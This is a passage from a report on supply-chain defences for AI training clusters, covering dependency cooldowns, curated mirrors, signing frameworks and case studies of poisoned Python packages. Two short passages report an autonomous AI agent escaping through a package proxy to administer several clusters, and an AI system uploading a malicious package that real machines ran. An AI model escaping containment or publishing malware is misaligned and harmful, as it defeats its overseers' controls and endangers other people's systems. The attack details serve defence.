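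A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that outside scanners and reviewers find a release at a rate of *s* per day, and that each of the *n* machines where the malicious code is active gives it away at a rate of *p* per day. If the rates are constant and independent,

S(d) = e^(−(s + pn)d).

Suppose each active infection has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the release each day (*p* = 1/10,000) and scanners catch nothing (*s* = 0). With 10,000 active infections, 37% of poisoned releases go undetected for a day and about 0.1% for a week. With ten active infections, 99% go undetected for a week and 84% for 180 days. The numbers are invented, but cutting active infections by a factor of 1,000 makes the expected time to detection 1,000 times longer. A delay therefore filters out mass theft far better than espionage, which infects fewer targets.

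How long a poisoned release goes undetected depends on what the attacker wants, and state attackers are not always patient. The axios maintainer noticed that the approach matched one Google had described for UNC1069, a group it links to North Korea. If that group was responsible, a state-linked attacker lost its access to axios within three hours because it went after every user at once. M.E.Doc's attackers exposed their back door by launching NotPetya. If they had only been spying, it might have gone undetected for much longer.

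How much waiting helps also depends on the kind of software. Security companies scan npm and PyPI continuously, and the code there is mostly readable. An accelerator driver is more like Orion, because one vendor compiles it and ships it through its own channel. Fewer outsiders are likely to reverse-engineer each version, so *s* is probably much lower. A week's wait is good protection against another attack like those on axios or LiteLLM, the AI library that attackers poisoned in March 2026, but it offers little against a driver poisoned to steal one company's weights.

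### Cooldown settings in package managers

The main JavaScript and Python installers all added a cooldown between September 2025 and April 2026. The table shows their settings and those of Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing updates.

| Tool | Setting | Default | Main ways past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age`, in days (since February 2026) | Off | A list of exempt packages |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes (since September 2025) | One day, loosely enforced | A list of exempt packages; under the default, a younger release if no older one fits |
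| uv | `--exclude-newer` (relative ages since December 2025) | Off | Overrides for single packages |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` (since January 2026, relative ages since April) | Off | Any command without the option; indexes without upload times |
| Dependabot | `cooldown` (since July 2025) | Three days | Security updates; anything people install by hand |

To require an age of seven days, an engineer would type:

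```
npm install --min-release-age=7
pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P7D -r requirements.txt
```

These options act when the installer chooses a version. `npm ci` installs the versions already fixed in the lockfile, so the age check has no effect. A cluster that installs from lockfiles therefore needs to apply the cooldown when somebody updates the lockfile. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm also checks the versions in the lockfile if the operator has set an age explicitly, and it stops if one is too young. Santos-Grueiro advises setting the age explicitly because this also turns off the loose default.

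pip's option depends on the upload times that an index supplies. Schneider warns that behind some mirrors it silently does nothing, which is awkward for a cluster that installs everything from a mirror. npm fails more safely and reports an error if no version is old enough.

Dependabot's three-day default cooldown dates from July 2026, according to a GitHub notice that Willison (2026) quotes. Few projects had turned the feature on before then. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects with a Dependabot configuration had adopted a cooldown by the end of April, usually of seven days. Another project had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so Dependabot ignored the line and the project had no cooldown.

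For GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures a release's age from the date of the commit its tag points to, so an action released yesterday from a 100-day-old commit passes a seven-day check immediately. An attacker could also backdate the commit, because Git records whatever date the committer's machine supplies.

### Free riding

If everyone waits a week, the malicious code may just go unnoticed for a week. Cal Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* adds the moral complaint that people with cooldowns use everyone else as unpaid beta testers and wait for them to get hacked.

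In the model, if everyone waited, *n* would fall to almost nothing and only *s* would remain. According to Brockmeier, Woodruff replies that *s* is large. Security companies compete to find malware first, so a user who waits relies mostly on them and not on other victims. Also, some people will always install new versions at once. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

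There is decent evidence that scanners can find malware without waiting for victims. The scanner in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day. But scanners also miss malware. The 219 malicious packages that *Cutting the Gordian Knot* uncovered had been downloaded 39,420 times in three months, and someone running a development version of Debian discovered the xz backdoor after noticing that logins had become slow. If that person had waited another week to install that version, the discovery might have come a week later.

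Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds each release for a few days before serving it to the public. Debian does something similar, holding packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. It would also give maintainers time to notice a release they didn't make, which would make stolen publishing credentials less valuable. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better but thought it would be hard to take away instant publication now that developers expect it.

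For a cluster operator, the practical objection to waiting, that someone else has to install the release first, is strongest for specialised software. A popular npm package has many users who install new releases immediately. Firmware for a new accelerator may have only a few large customers at first, and if they all wait 30 days for someone else to try it, nobody learns anything in that time.

### Attackers who wait

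*on dependency cooldowns* objects that Woodruff's figures date from a time when attackers expected their targets to update quickly. If a seven-day cooldown became normal, attackers could program their malware to do nothing for eight days. *ConfuGuard* (2025) examined 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names and found that in 13.3% of them the malware arrived five or more days after the first release, which shows that some attackers will wait to build up a user base. That wait would not have defeated a cooldown that counts from each version's own publication, because the cooldown would still have applied to the malicious version.

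Waiting is risky for the attacker, though. Scanners can examine a dormant release as easily as an active one, and a maintainer whose account has published an unexpected version may notice it within minutes. A criminal with stolen credentials risks losing access each day they wait. Woodruff, writing as yossarian on a discussion site, answered the same criticism in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. He said that cooldowns would have been an extremely good defence even with half the measured effect. That seems right for mass theft, but it offers little reassurance about intelligence agencies, which can wait and already do.

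An attacker could get around the cooldown faster by passing the malicious version off as a security fix, because Dependabot proposes security fixes immediately. The attacker could report a flaw in the previous version to hurry users onto the poisoned one. On GitHub, a maintainer normally has to approve the security advisory first, so this is harder unless the attacker controls the maintainer's account, as the axios attacker did.

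### Waiting without looking

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a release's age is a poor substitute for knowing what it contains, because a patient or targeted attack can outlast any waiting period. Sonatype has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that inspects releases and blocks suspicious ones. Datadog also sells scanning tools but recommends a week's cooldown, and Sonatype itself accepts short cooldowns as an extra layer of defense.

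Waiting seven days makes a release safer only to the extent that someone competent examines it in that time. An operator can reasonably assume this happens for a popular Python package, but has less reason to assume it for a closed driver or a firmware image. In those cases, the operator may need to use the wait to examine the file or have someone else do so.

The operator also has to act on what others find. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that 72% of the malicious files it studied were still downloaded for a long time after they were discovered, and that some mirrors do not copy PyPI's deletions. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors. A cluster that copies a release on the first day and installs it on the eighth can install malware that PyPI deleted a week earlier, unless it checks for withdrawals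 and security advisories just before installing.

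## Internal mirrors and curated repositories

Lockfiles and cooldowns usually depend on each machine's settings, so an engineer who forgets one option can install whatever is currently on a public registry. An operator can enforce the same rules in one place by making the cluster install only from a mirror, which is an internal copy of a package, container or operating system repository. A mirror that admits only files that have passed stated checks is called a curated repository.

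### From the public registry to the cluster

Suppose an engineer wants a new version of PyTorch. A machine outside the cluster, with internet access but no access to weights, downloads that version and its dependencies into a quarantine area that no cluster machine can read. The files can stay there for the cooldown period, so the operator doesn't have to rely on each installer's minimum-age setting.

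The operator then checks the vendor's signature, if there is one, and compares each file's digest with one obtained separately, for example from the vendor's website. The Enduring Security Framework's *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2022), US government guidance for software customers, recommends that customers require a hash or signature they can verify independently, for updates as well as original products. It also warns that the delivered product may not be the one the customer evaluated. A mirror can prevent this by recording the file's digest before the evaluation and checking the file against it at publication.

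Next, some scanners check for known malware, while others list each file's components and look up their known flaws. A clean result can be misleading. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain* describes a scan of open-source flight control software that found no problems in the components that ship in the product. A third of those components had no usable version number, so the scanner could not match them to flaws that affect particular versions.

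Someone other than the engineer who asked for the release approves it. The operator then copies the files to an internal repository that cluster machines can read but not change.

The last step is to block every route by which software could reach the cluster without going through the mirror. Otherwise, an installer with default settings will download packages from PyPI. If a firewall refuses all outgoing connections, that installer will fail with an error instead of installing unchecked packages. Some routes are easy to overlook, such as container images that engineers built elsewhere, a vendor technician's laptop, and the separate network that carries firmware to management controllers.

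### Caching proxies, snapshots and allowlists

Many internal repositories skip most of these steps. Docker describes how to set up a proxy that downloads images for developers and stores their layers locally. This makes builds faster and gives administrators one place to manage access and see who downloaded what. But a plain caching proxy doesn't hold back new releases, so developers can download one published a minute ago.

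| Type | What happens when upstream publishes a release | When a poisoned release gets in | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching proxy | The proxy fetches it the first time someone asks | Whenever someone asks for it | Little protection |
| Frozen snapshot | Nothing, until the operator takes a new snapshot | If it is upstream when the operator takes the snapshot | Security fixes wait too |
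| Allowlist | Nothing, until someone approves that exact version | If the reviewer approves it | Work for every version of every package |

The malicious axios 1.14.1 was available for 2.9 hours. A weekly snapshot taken at a random time would have a 2.9/168, or about 1.7%, chance of including a release like that. The xz back door stayed public for 34 days, so every weekly snapshot in that period would have included it. Snapshots, much like cooldowns, therefore give little protection against malicious releases that stay public for weeks.

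A caching proxy can keep serving a malicious release after the public registry has removed it, as can PyPI mirrors that do not copy deletions.

Operators can combine the methods by freezing a snapshot and then admitting urgent fixes one at a time. A pure allowlist is safer but laborious, because it must also cover transitive dependencies.

### Private packages with public names

A company may have an internal Python package called `clusterlog`, at version 1.4. A stranger can upload a different package named `clusterlog` to PyPI and number it 99.0. If the company's engineers use pip's `--extra-index-url` option to add their private index, pip searches both that index and PyPI and installs the highest version it finds, which is the stranger's.

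The security researcher Alex Birsan publicised this technique, called dependency confusion, in 2021 after using it to run harmless code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. In December 2022, an attacker used it against PyTorch's test builds with a fake `torchtriton` package.

Installing everything from a mirror doesn't solve the problem if the mirror merges private and public packages into one list, because the mirror itself will then offer version 99.0. It has to match each package name to one source before it compares versions. If `clusterlog` is private, the mirror should search only the private repository and return an error if the package isn't there. Falling back to PyPI would be dangerous because an old script may still request an internal package long after someone has deleted it.

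Some tools help prevent a public package from replacing a private one with the same name. npm has scopes, which are prefixes such as `@company/`, and an installer can send every request for a scope to one registry. uv searches its indexes in order and by default stops at the first one that has the name, which works as long as the private index comes first and still has the package. A lockfile with digests also blocks the substitution if whoever created it got the right package.

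### The WSUS flaw

An attacker who controls a mirror may be able to run code on every machine that installs from it. Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) is Microsoft's software for running a mirror. It downloads Microsoft's updates once and distributes them across an organisation's network.

In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in WSUS (CVE-2025-59287) that let a remote attacker without an account run any code on the server, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Windows Server WSUS Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*. MS-ISAC's *A Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Server Update Services (WSUS)* (2025) warned that the attacker could then send malicious updates to client devices.

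CISA's *Microsoft Releases Out-of-Band Security Update to Mitigate CVE-2025-59287* (2025) explained that the patch Microsoft released on 14 October did not fully fix the flaw. Researchers published a technical analysis and working attack code, and Microsoft issued an emergency update on 23 October. The security company Sophos detected attacks the next day. An administrator who installed the first patch immediately was still vulnerable for nine days, and one who then held the emergency update for a week would have been exposed while attackers were exploiting the flaw.

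Sophos' *Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) vulnerability abused to harvest sensitive data* describes attackers who stole information, which is less serious than poisoning updates. Windows checks that updates carry an accepted signature, but in 2015 Paul Stone and Alex Chapman showed that a fake WSUS server could still deliver PsExec, a genuine tool signed by Microsoft, with instructions to run any command.

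What an intruder can do with a hijacked mirror depends largely on whose signature the clients check. If the mirror passes on Ubuntu's packages with Canonical's signed index, an intruder can withhold updates but can't alter a package without clients detecting it. A curated repository that leaves some packages out can't use Canonical's index, so the operator has to create a new one and sign it. If the signing key is on the mirror, an intruder can use it to sign anything.

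### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for dividing signing authority so that one stolen key isn't enough to distribute malware. It grew out of research that Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine published in 2010. TUF has four main roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where to keep the keys | What a thief can do with this role's keys alone |
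|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline, divided among several people | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | The name, length and digest of each approved file | Offline | Sign a false list, but not deliver it to clients as current |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | Often on the server | Very little |
| Timestamp | A pointer to the newest snapshot, valid for perhaps a day | On the server | Hide new releases until other signatures expire |

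The administrator installs a copy of the root list on each client in advance. To fetch an update, the client checks for a newer root list, then downloads the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and the file, in that order. At each step it checks the signatures and compares what it has received with the previous step. It also rejects lists that have expired or are older than ones it has already seen. Without these last two checks, an attacker could keep offering an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw.

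An intruder who takes over the server gets the timestamp key and probably the snapshot key. With these keys, the intruder can hold back security fixes for a while but cannot add a file, because the targets keys are stored elsewhere.

TUF also lets a role require several signatures. Suppose three people each hold a targets key and the clients demand signatures from two of them. If an attacker has a probability *q* of stealing any one key, and the thefts are independent, the probability of getting at least two is

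3q² − 2q³.

With *q* = 5%, this is about 0.7%. The real figure would be higher if all three people kept their keys on the same kind of laptop, because a single flaw could then expose all the keys.

TUF can't protect a cluster whose approvers have accepted a poisoned release such as Orion's. The operator also has to add software that checks the files before installation, because Linux package managers such as apt do not read TUF's lists.

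### The mirror as a way out

A proxy connected to both the cluster and the internet can also carry data out. Sonatype describes an intrusion in which an autonomous AI agent went from running code in one container to administering several clusters in under 13 hours. The agent escaped through a package proxy with internet access.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after a security incident involving Hugging Face, describes new network controls for its research clusters, designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give an attacker internet access. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and said that securing these environments had caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

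OpenAI went further in October, announcing that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models use a stored copy of the web instead, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI gave more detail on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

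These measures are mainly meant to contain the model. Machines without internet access still need drivers and packages, and a poisoned release can reach them through a mirror. For a cluster that holds weights, it is safer to fetch files on one machine and serve them from another. The serving machine should have no route to the internet, and files should move only inwards, through a one-way link or on physical media.

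### Iron Bank

The US Defense Department's Iron Bank is one of the largest curated repositories that outsiders can examine. It belongs to Platform One, an Air Force software programme, and has more than 1,000 container images, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It is free to use and was still releasing new versions of its vulnerability tracker in February 2026.

The vendor or another contributor does most of the hardening. They write a build recipe that starts from an Iron Bank base image and lists every outside file with its digest. Iron Bank's *Getting Started* also requires the program to run without administrator rights unless there is a good reason. As *Understanding the Pipeline* explains, the build runs offline and can use only the listed files, existing Iron Bank images and proxies for Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby packages. If the build tries to reach the internet,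 the cluster refuses the connection and the build fails. Scanners then check for known flaws, known malware, exposed passwords and insecure settings, and the pipeline signs the finished image.

Iron Bank's staff check a project before they merge it into the published branch, but they no longer "approve" images for use. Instead, each image shows what percentage of its scanner findings staff have reviewed by hand, along with the contributor's explanations. Iron Bank's *Findings Verified* warns that a high score does not necessarily mean the container is good. According to Iron Bank's *Overview*, staff need not review every finding before publication, except for images in Big Bang, Platform One's own bundle.

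Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* requires contributors to explain a critical finding within five days and fix or mitigate it within 15 days. If they miss the deadlines, Iron Bank marks the image as non-compliant but leaves it available, according to its *ABC/ORAs*. Nobody can delete old images. A contributor can archive one, which hides it from the public, but users can still download it.

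Iron Bank is designed to fix known flaws quickly, which makes it weaker against new poisoned releases. It rebuilds images every 24 hours with updated operating system packages and asks contributors to submit each new version of their application by the day of its public release, the opposite of a cooldown. Iron Bank's *Available Nexus Proxy Repositories* tells contributors to pin their packages so that nightly rebuilds don't bring in unexpected versions. For Python, however, it says that listing the top-level packages is enough, so transitive dependencies can still change. A poisoned dependency could enter an image overnight unless the proxy or a scanner blocked it.

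Iron Bank's scanners might well miss a program that, like Orion, was poisoned before release. Iron Bank does no static code analysis (examining code for suspicious or faulty patterns without running it), its dependency scan can't stop a build, and tests that run the image are optional. The files a contributor lists may be compiled programs, and the contributor supplies their digests, so a poisoned program would pass the digest check.

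Iron Bank's *Verified Publisher Program* describes an invitation-only scheme in which Iron Bank copies the vendor's finished image and scans it, rather than building the image itself. One sample entry on that page identifies the image by the tag "latest".

An essay on a personal website, also called *Iron Bank*, asks whether the vetting covers a program's authors, the people who contribute the container, the software or the image. The documentation suggests that it mostly covers the image. No outside audit of the pipeline appears to be public. A cluster operator could reasonably use Iron Bank as a source for a mirror, but should still put its images through quarantine and a cooldown.

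### Google's and Docker's alternatives

Google's Assured Open Source Software supplies open-source packages that Google has compiled from source on its own systems, tested and signed. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and uploads a malicious file to PyPI without changing the project's source code, Google's version will not contain the malicious code. If the attacker has changed the source, Google may compile the malicious code into its version. Google also cannot rebuild programs whose source it doesn't have, which excludes many accelerator drivers and libraries.

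Docker Hardened Images are closer to Iron Bank's product. Docker attaches signed statements about how it built each image and what the image contains, and customers can verify the signatures. It also publishes compliance scans, but the scores need careful reading. In one sample from Docker, an image scored 100 out of 100 after passing 91 of 198 checks, because the other 107 did not apply.

Smaller images have fewer components that can contain flaws. RapidFort's *Hardened Images Pilot Program* offers 25 images on Iron Bank that typically have 60–80% fewer known flaws than the community versions, though that is the vendor's own figure. Removing components also reduces the number of suppliers an attacker could compromise to poison a release.

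### Storage and staff

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost of a mirror. Iron Bank limits images to 20 gigabytes, so a full copy of 1,000 images would take at most 20 terabytes, which is small for a cluster that handles terabyte-scale models. Keeping every nightly rebuild for a year could take up to 7.3 petabytes, but the actual total would be lower because images share many layers and a registry needs to store each layer only once.

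The people who review packages probably cost more. According to Iron Bank, parts of its process are manual and take substantial human effort, even though its contributors do most of the hardening. If an operator's allowlist had 1,000 packages, each with one new version a month, and each version took 15 minutes to check, the checks would take 250 hours a month, or between one and two full-time jobs. In 15 minutes, a reviewer can read the scan results and release notes, but rarely the code.

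## Poisoned machine learning packages: PyTorch-nightly, Ultralytics and LiteLLM

Attackers have repeatedly poisoned Python packages that AI developers use. Several of the projects have published detailed accounts of what went wrong, so pins, cooldowns and mirrors can be tested against real attacks. The best-documented cases are PyTorch's test builds (2022), the computer vision library Ultralytics (2024) and LiteLLM (2026), which gives programs one interface to AI models from many companies.

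### PyTorch-nightly, December 2022

PyTorch publishes an experimental build every night. In 2022 the Linux build needed a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch distributed from its own index. In a case of dependency confusion, somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and from 25 December pip installed that one instead.

PyTorch learned of the fake package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December, after five days in which it had not known of the attack. It removed the dependency about six hours later, in a commit timed 22:49, according to *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum (PyTorch, 2022). It also took down the affected builds, renamed its own package and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. The attack did not affect the stable releases. PyTorch gave no download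 count.

The fake package collected the computer's name, the user's name and the environment variables, which often include passwords. It also copied the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could take at most about 100 megabytes from the home directory, which is enough to steal keys but far too little to steal terabytes of model weights.

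The program sent the data out as encrypted DNS queries. DNS queries are the lookups that turn domain names into network addresses, and some firewalls let them through even when they block web traffic. A cluster that allowed lookups only through its own name server should have blocked the upload, because the program sent its queries to a server the attacker chose.

The malicious program ran only when other code imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default, so many people who installed the package may have lost no data. Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Nobody can verify the deletion, and a harmless demonstration would not have needed to collect private keys.

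### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics had almost 60 million total downloads when attackers poisoned it, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. PyPI's analysis doesn't give a separate download count for the four malicious versions.

The attackers got into Ultralytics through an already reported flaw in the project's GitHub Actions scripts. Such a flaw lets an outsider propose a code change with a command hidden in, for example, its title, which the script then runs. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attackers tampered with the build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time. The project's normal release process then added the malicious code to the genuine library. The compromised library installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys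 Cryptominer*).

The times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

| Version | Published (UTC) | Time available | How it reached PyPI | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 12 hours 24 minutes | The project's release process | Valid |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 hour | The project's release process | Valid |
| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | 7 December, from 01:41 | About 8 hours for 8.3.45 | Direct upload with a compromised token | None |

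Version 8.3.42 came out three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and also contained the malware. The second wave followed two days later because nobody had revoked an old PyPI token, a long-lived password for publishing packages. The project had moved to short-lived credentials by then and probably no longer needed the token, but the build scripts could still read it.

*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes how users noticed the attack. Some saw that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported that the processor was running at 100%. Mining uses a lot of computing power, so this malware was unusually easy to spot.

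Provenance is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file. The head of Ultralytics said the attack had "bypassed" PyPI's provenance signing. Socket recounts that Woodruff, whose company had helped build the system, disagreed and pointed out that the first two malicious versions had valid records. Those records correctly showed that the files came from the project's own release process, but could not reveal that the cache had contaminated the build.

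Investigators could still use the provenance records to rule out a stolen token in the first wave, so the malicious code must have been in the source or come from the build. The second wave had no records, which suggested a stolen token. An installer that required provenance would have blocked the second wave but not the first.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

The first attack on LiteLLM began with the Trivy compromise. LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its code for flaws and had not pinned the version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that every step of LiteLLM's build ran in one shared environment that held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. They believe that a poisoned copy of Trivy ran during a scan and gave the attackers those credentials. The attackers could then upload packages without changing LiteLLM's source code.

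| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Attackers poison Trivy |
| 24 March, 10:39 | They upload LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards |
| About 12:00 | The first report reaches PyPI |
| About 13:10 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |
| 27 March | The attackers poison the Python library of Telnyx, a telecommunications company |

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file called `litellm_init.pth`. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that Python can run code from `.pth` files whenever it starts, so every Python program in the same installation set off the malware. On a training server, this could include a training job that never used LiteLLM.

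According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens, and sent them to a lookalike domain. The attackers had first stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials, then used them to steal credentials from its users. Ofonagoro reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (August 2026) that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines.

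PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned LiteLLM package in 2 hours and 32 minutes. By comparing this with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installs took the newest version. There were fewer victims than downloads, because one build system can download a package many times. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and quarantined the package itself.

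The attackers made a mistake that helped expose the attack: the `.pth` file started a new Python process, which triggered the file again, until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon traced such a crash to LiteLLM. When users raised the alarm on GitHub, the project owner's account closed the discussion and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The axios attackers had also deleted warnings. A project's own pages are therefore not a reliable source of warnings for operators, because whoever has stolen a maintainer's account may control those pages too. PyPI's separate reporting system received 13 reports about LiteLLM.

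### LiteLLM again, and other cases from 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build, pinned its GitHub Actions and began signing its container images. On 21 October attackers poisoned it again. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM accidentally published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

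On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used this token to steal tokens from two engineers, then to override a required approval and point the release system at a malicious repository. Publishing normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. A few days earlier, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule to release fixes faster, so any one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

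The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the registry. During that time, the tags `latest` and even `main-stable` pointed to poisoned images (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). The package stole credentials and installed a back door that ran every time Python started (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*).

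The security company Wiz estimated that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they gave access to. As of Martin's report on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

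LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had built, signed and published the malware, so checking the signature would not have caught it. LiteLLM has since changed to a signing method with no stored key for thieves to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still sign whatever it built.

In May, attackers had also poisoned version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the Python library for using models from the French company Mistral, in a campaign that hit more than 170 npm packages. LiteLLM said it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and had never installed the library.

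An AI system, Claude, has also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour, according to Sharma's *Anthropic Incident* (2026). Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but it had real internet access because of a configuration error described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Testing the controls against the attacks

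The table assumes that the operator recorded the digest of a clean version before the attack and that the frozen mirror takes one snapshot a week at a random time. Each percentage is the chance that a snapshot would have included the malicious file.

| Attack | Digest pin | Seven-day cooldown | Frozen mirror | Rebuild from official source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch-nightly | Stops it: the fake has a different digest | Stops it, by about a day | Unreliable: 71%, if the mirror merges PyPI with PyTorch's index | Stops it, unless the build fetches `torchtriton` from PyPI |
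| Ultralytics, first wave | Stops it: the malware is only in new versions | Stops it: available for 13 hours in all | Probably stops it: 8% | Stops it: the source was clean and the cache was not |
| Ultralytics, second wave | Stops it, for the same reason | Stops it: about 8 hours | Probably stops it: about 5% | Stops it: the attackers bypassed the source |
| LiteLLM, March | Stops it, for the same reason | Stops it: 2.5 hours | Very probably stops it: 1.5% | Stops it: source installations were safe |
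| LiteLLM, October | Stops it, for packages and images | Stops it, if the delay also covers images | Very probably stops it: 1% for the package, 1.6% for images | Probably stops it: the malware came from another repository |

Pinning appears to work perfectly in the table only because the table assumes that nobody upgrades. An operator also needs the cooldown for protection when an engineer updates the lockfile. The cooldown would also have protected LiteLLM in March if LiteLLM had applied it to Trivy.

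A seven-day cooldown would have protected PyTorch-nightly users only narrowly. The fake `torchtriton` package was online for about five days, and PyTorch publicly warned users on 31 December, one day before the cooldown would have ended. A mirror that took `torchtriton` only from PyTorch's index would have been safe regardless of when it took its snapshot. A week's delay also defeats the purpose of a nightly build, but a cluster that holds valuable weights has little reason to run nightly builds.

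Rebuilding does well because none of these attacks put malicious code in the official source. The attackers added it during the build, uploaded it directly or kept it in another repository. October's result is less certain than the others because the attacker had owner-level access to every LiteLLM repository for 11 days and could have changed the official source too.

None of these attacks is known to have been a state operation against model weights. Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the hacking group linked to the March attack. The attackers wanted credentials or free computing power, and they hit everyone who installed the package. A high score in the table is therefore evidence about indiscriminate theft.

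Trend Micro argues that without the bug that crashed computers, nobody would have noticed the March attack on LiteLLM, and the thieves would still be collecting passwords. That is probably too pessimistic about mass theft, because three days later PyPI automatically quarantined the poisoned Telnyx library 3 hours and 42 minutes after its upload, when trusted reporters had flagged it. The concern is more serious for espionage, because a `.pth` file that stayed dormant outside one AI company's network would not have crashed McMahon's computer.

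## Reviewing dependency changes, and replacing what cannot be reviewed

An operator can use pins, cooldowns and mirrors and still admit code that nobody has read. To catch a back door that stays dormant for months, somebody has to examine what changed in each version. Where that is impossible, the operator can replace the vendor's software with something easier to trust.

### Comparing versions

Reading a whole package at every update would take too long, so reviewers usually read only the differences between the version they admitted and the proposed one. They need to compare the files the registry distributes. Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, part of the manual for a review tool, warns that the code in a project's public repository may not match the published package. The xz attacker relied on such a mismatch, putting part of the back door only in the release archive.

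| What to check | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Files with no counterpart in the repository | An attacker may have added them during the build or uploaded them directly | Ultralytics, LiteLLM |
| New dependencies, including transitive ones | The malicious code may be in a package that nobody chose | The helper package in axios |
| Code that runs at installation or start-up | It runs even if no program uses the package | LiteLLM's `.pth` file |
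| Compiled files and other binary data | Reviewers cannot read them | Accelerator libraries |
| A new maintainer or publishing method | It may mean a stolen account or a hostile takeover | Ultralytics' second wave, which had no provenance records |

Operators can't assume that a project has reviewed its own changes. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) examined the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. After excluding anything they could not trace to the source repository, they found that 52.5% of updates had been only partially code reviewed. Only 9% of packages had full review for every update in the sample.

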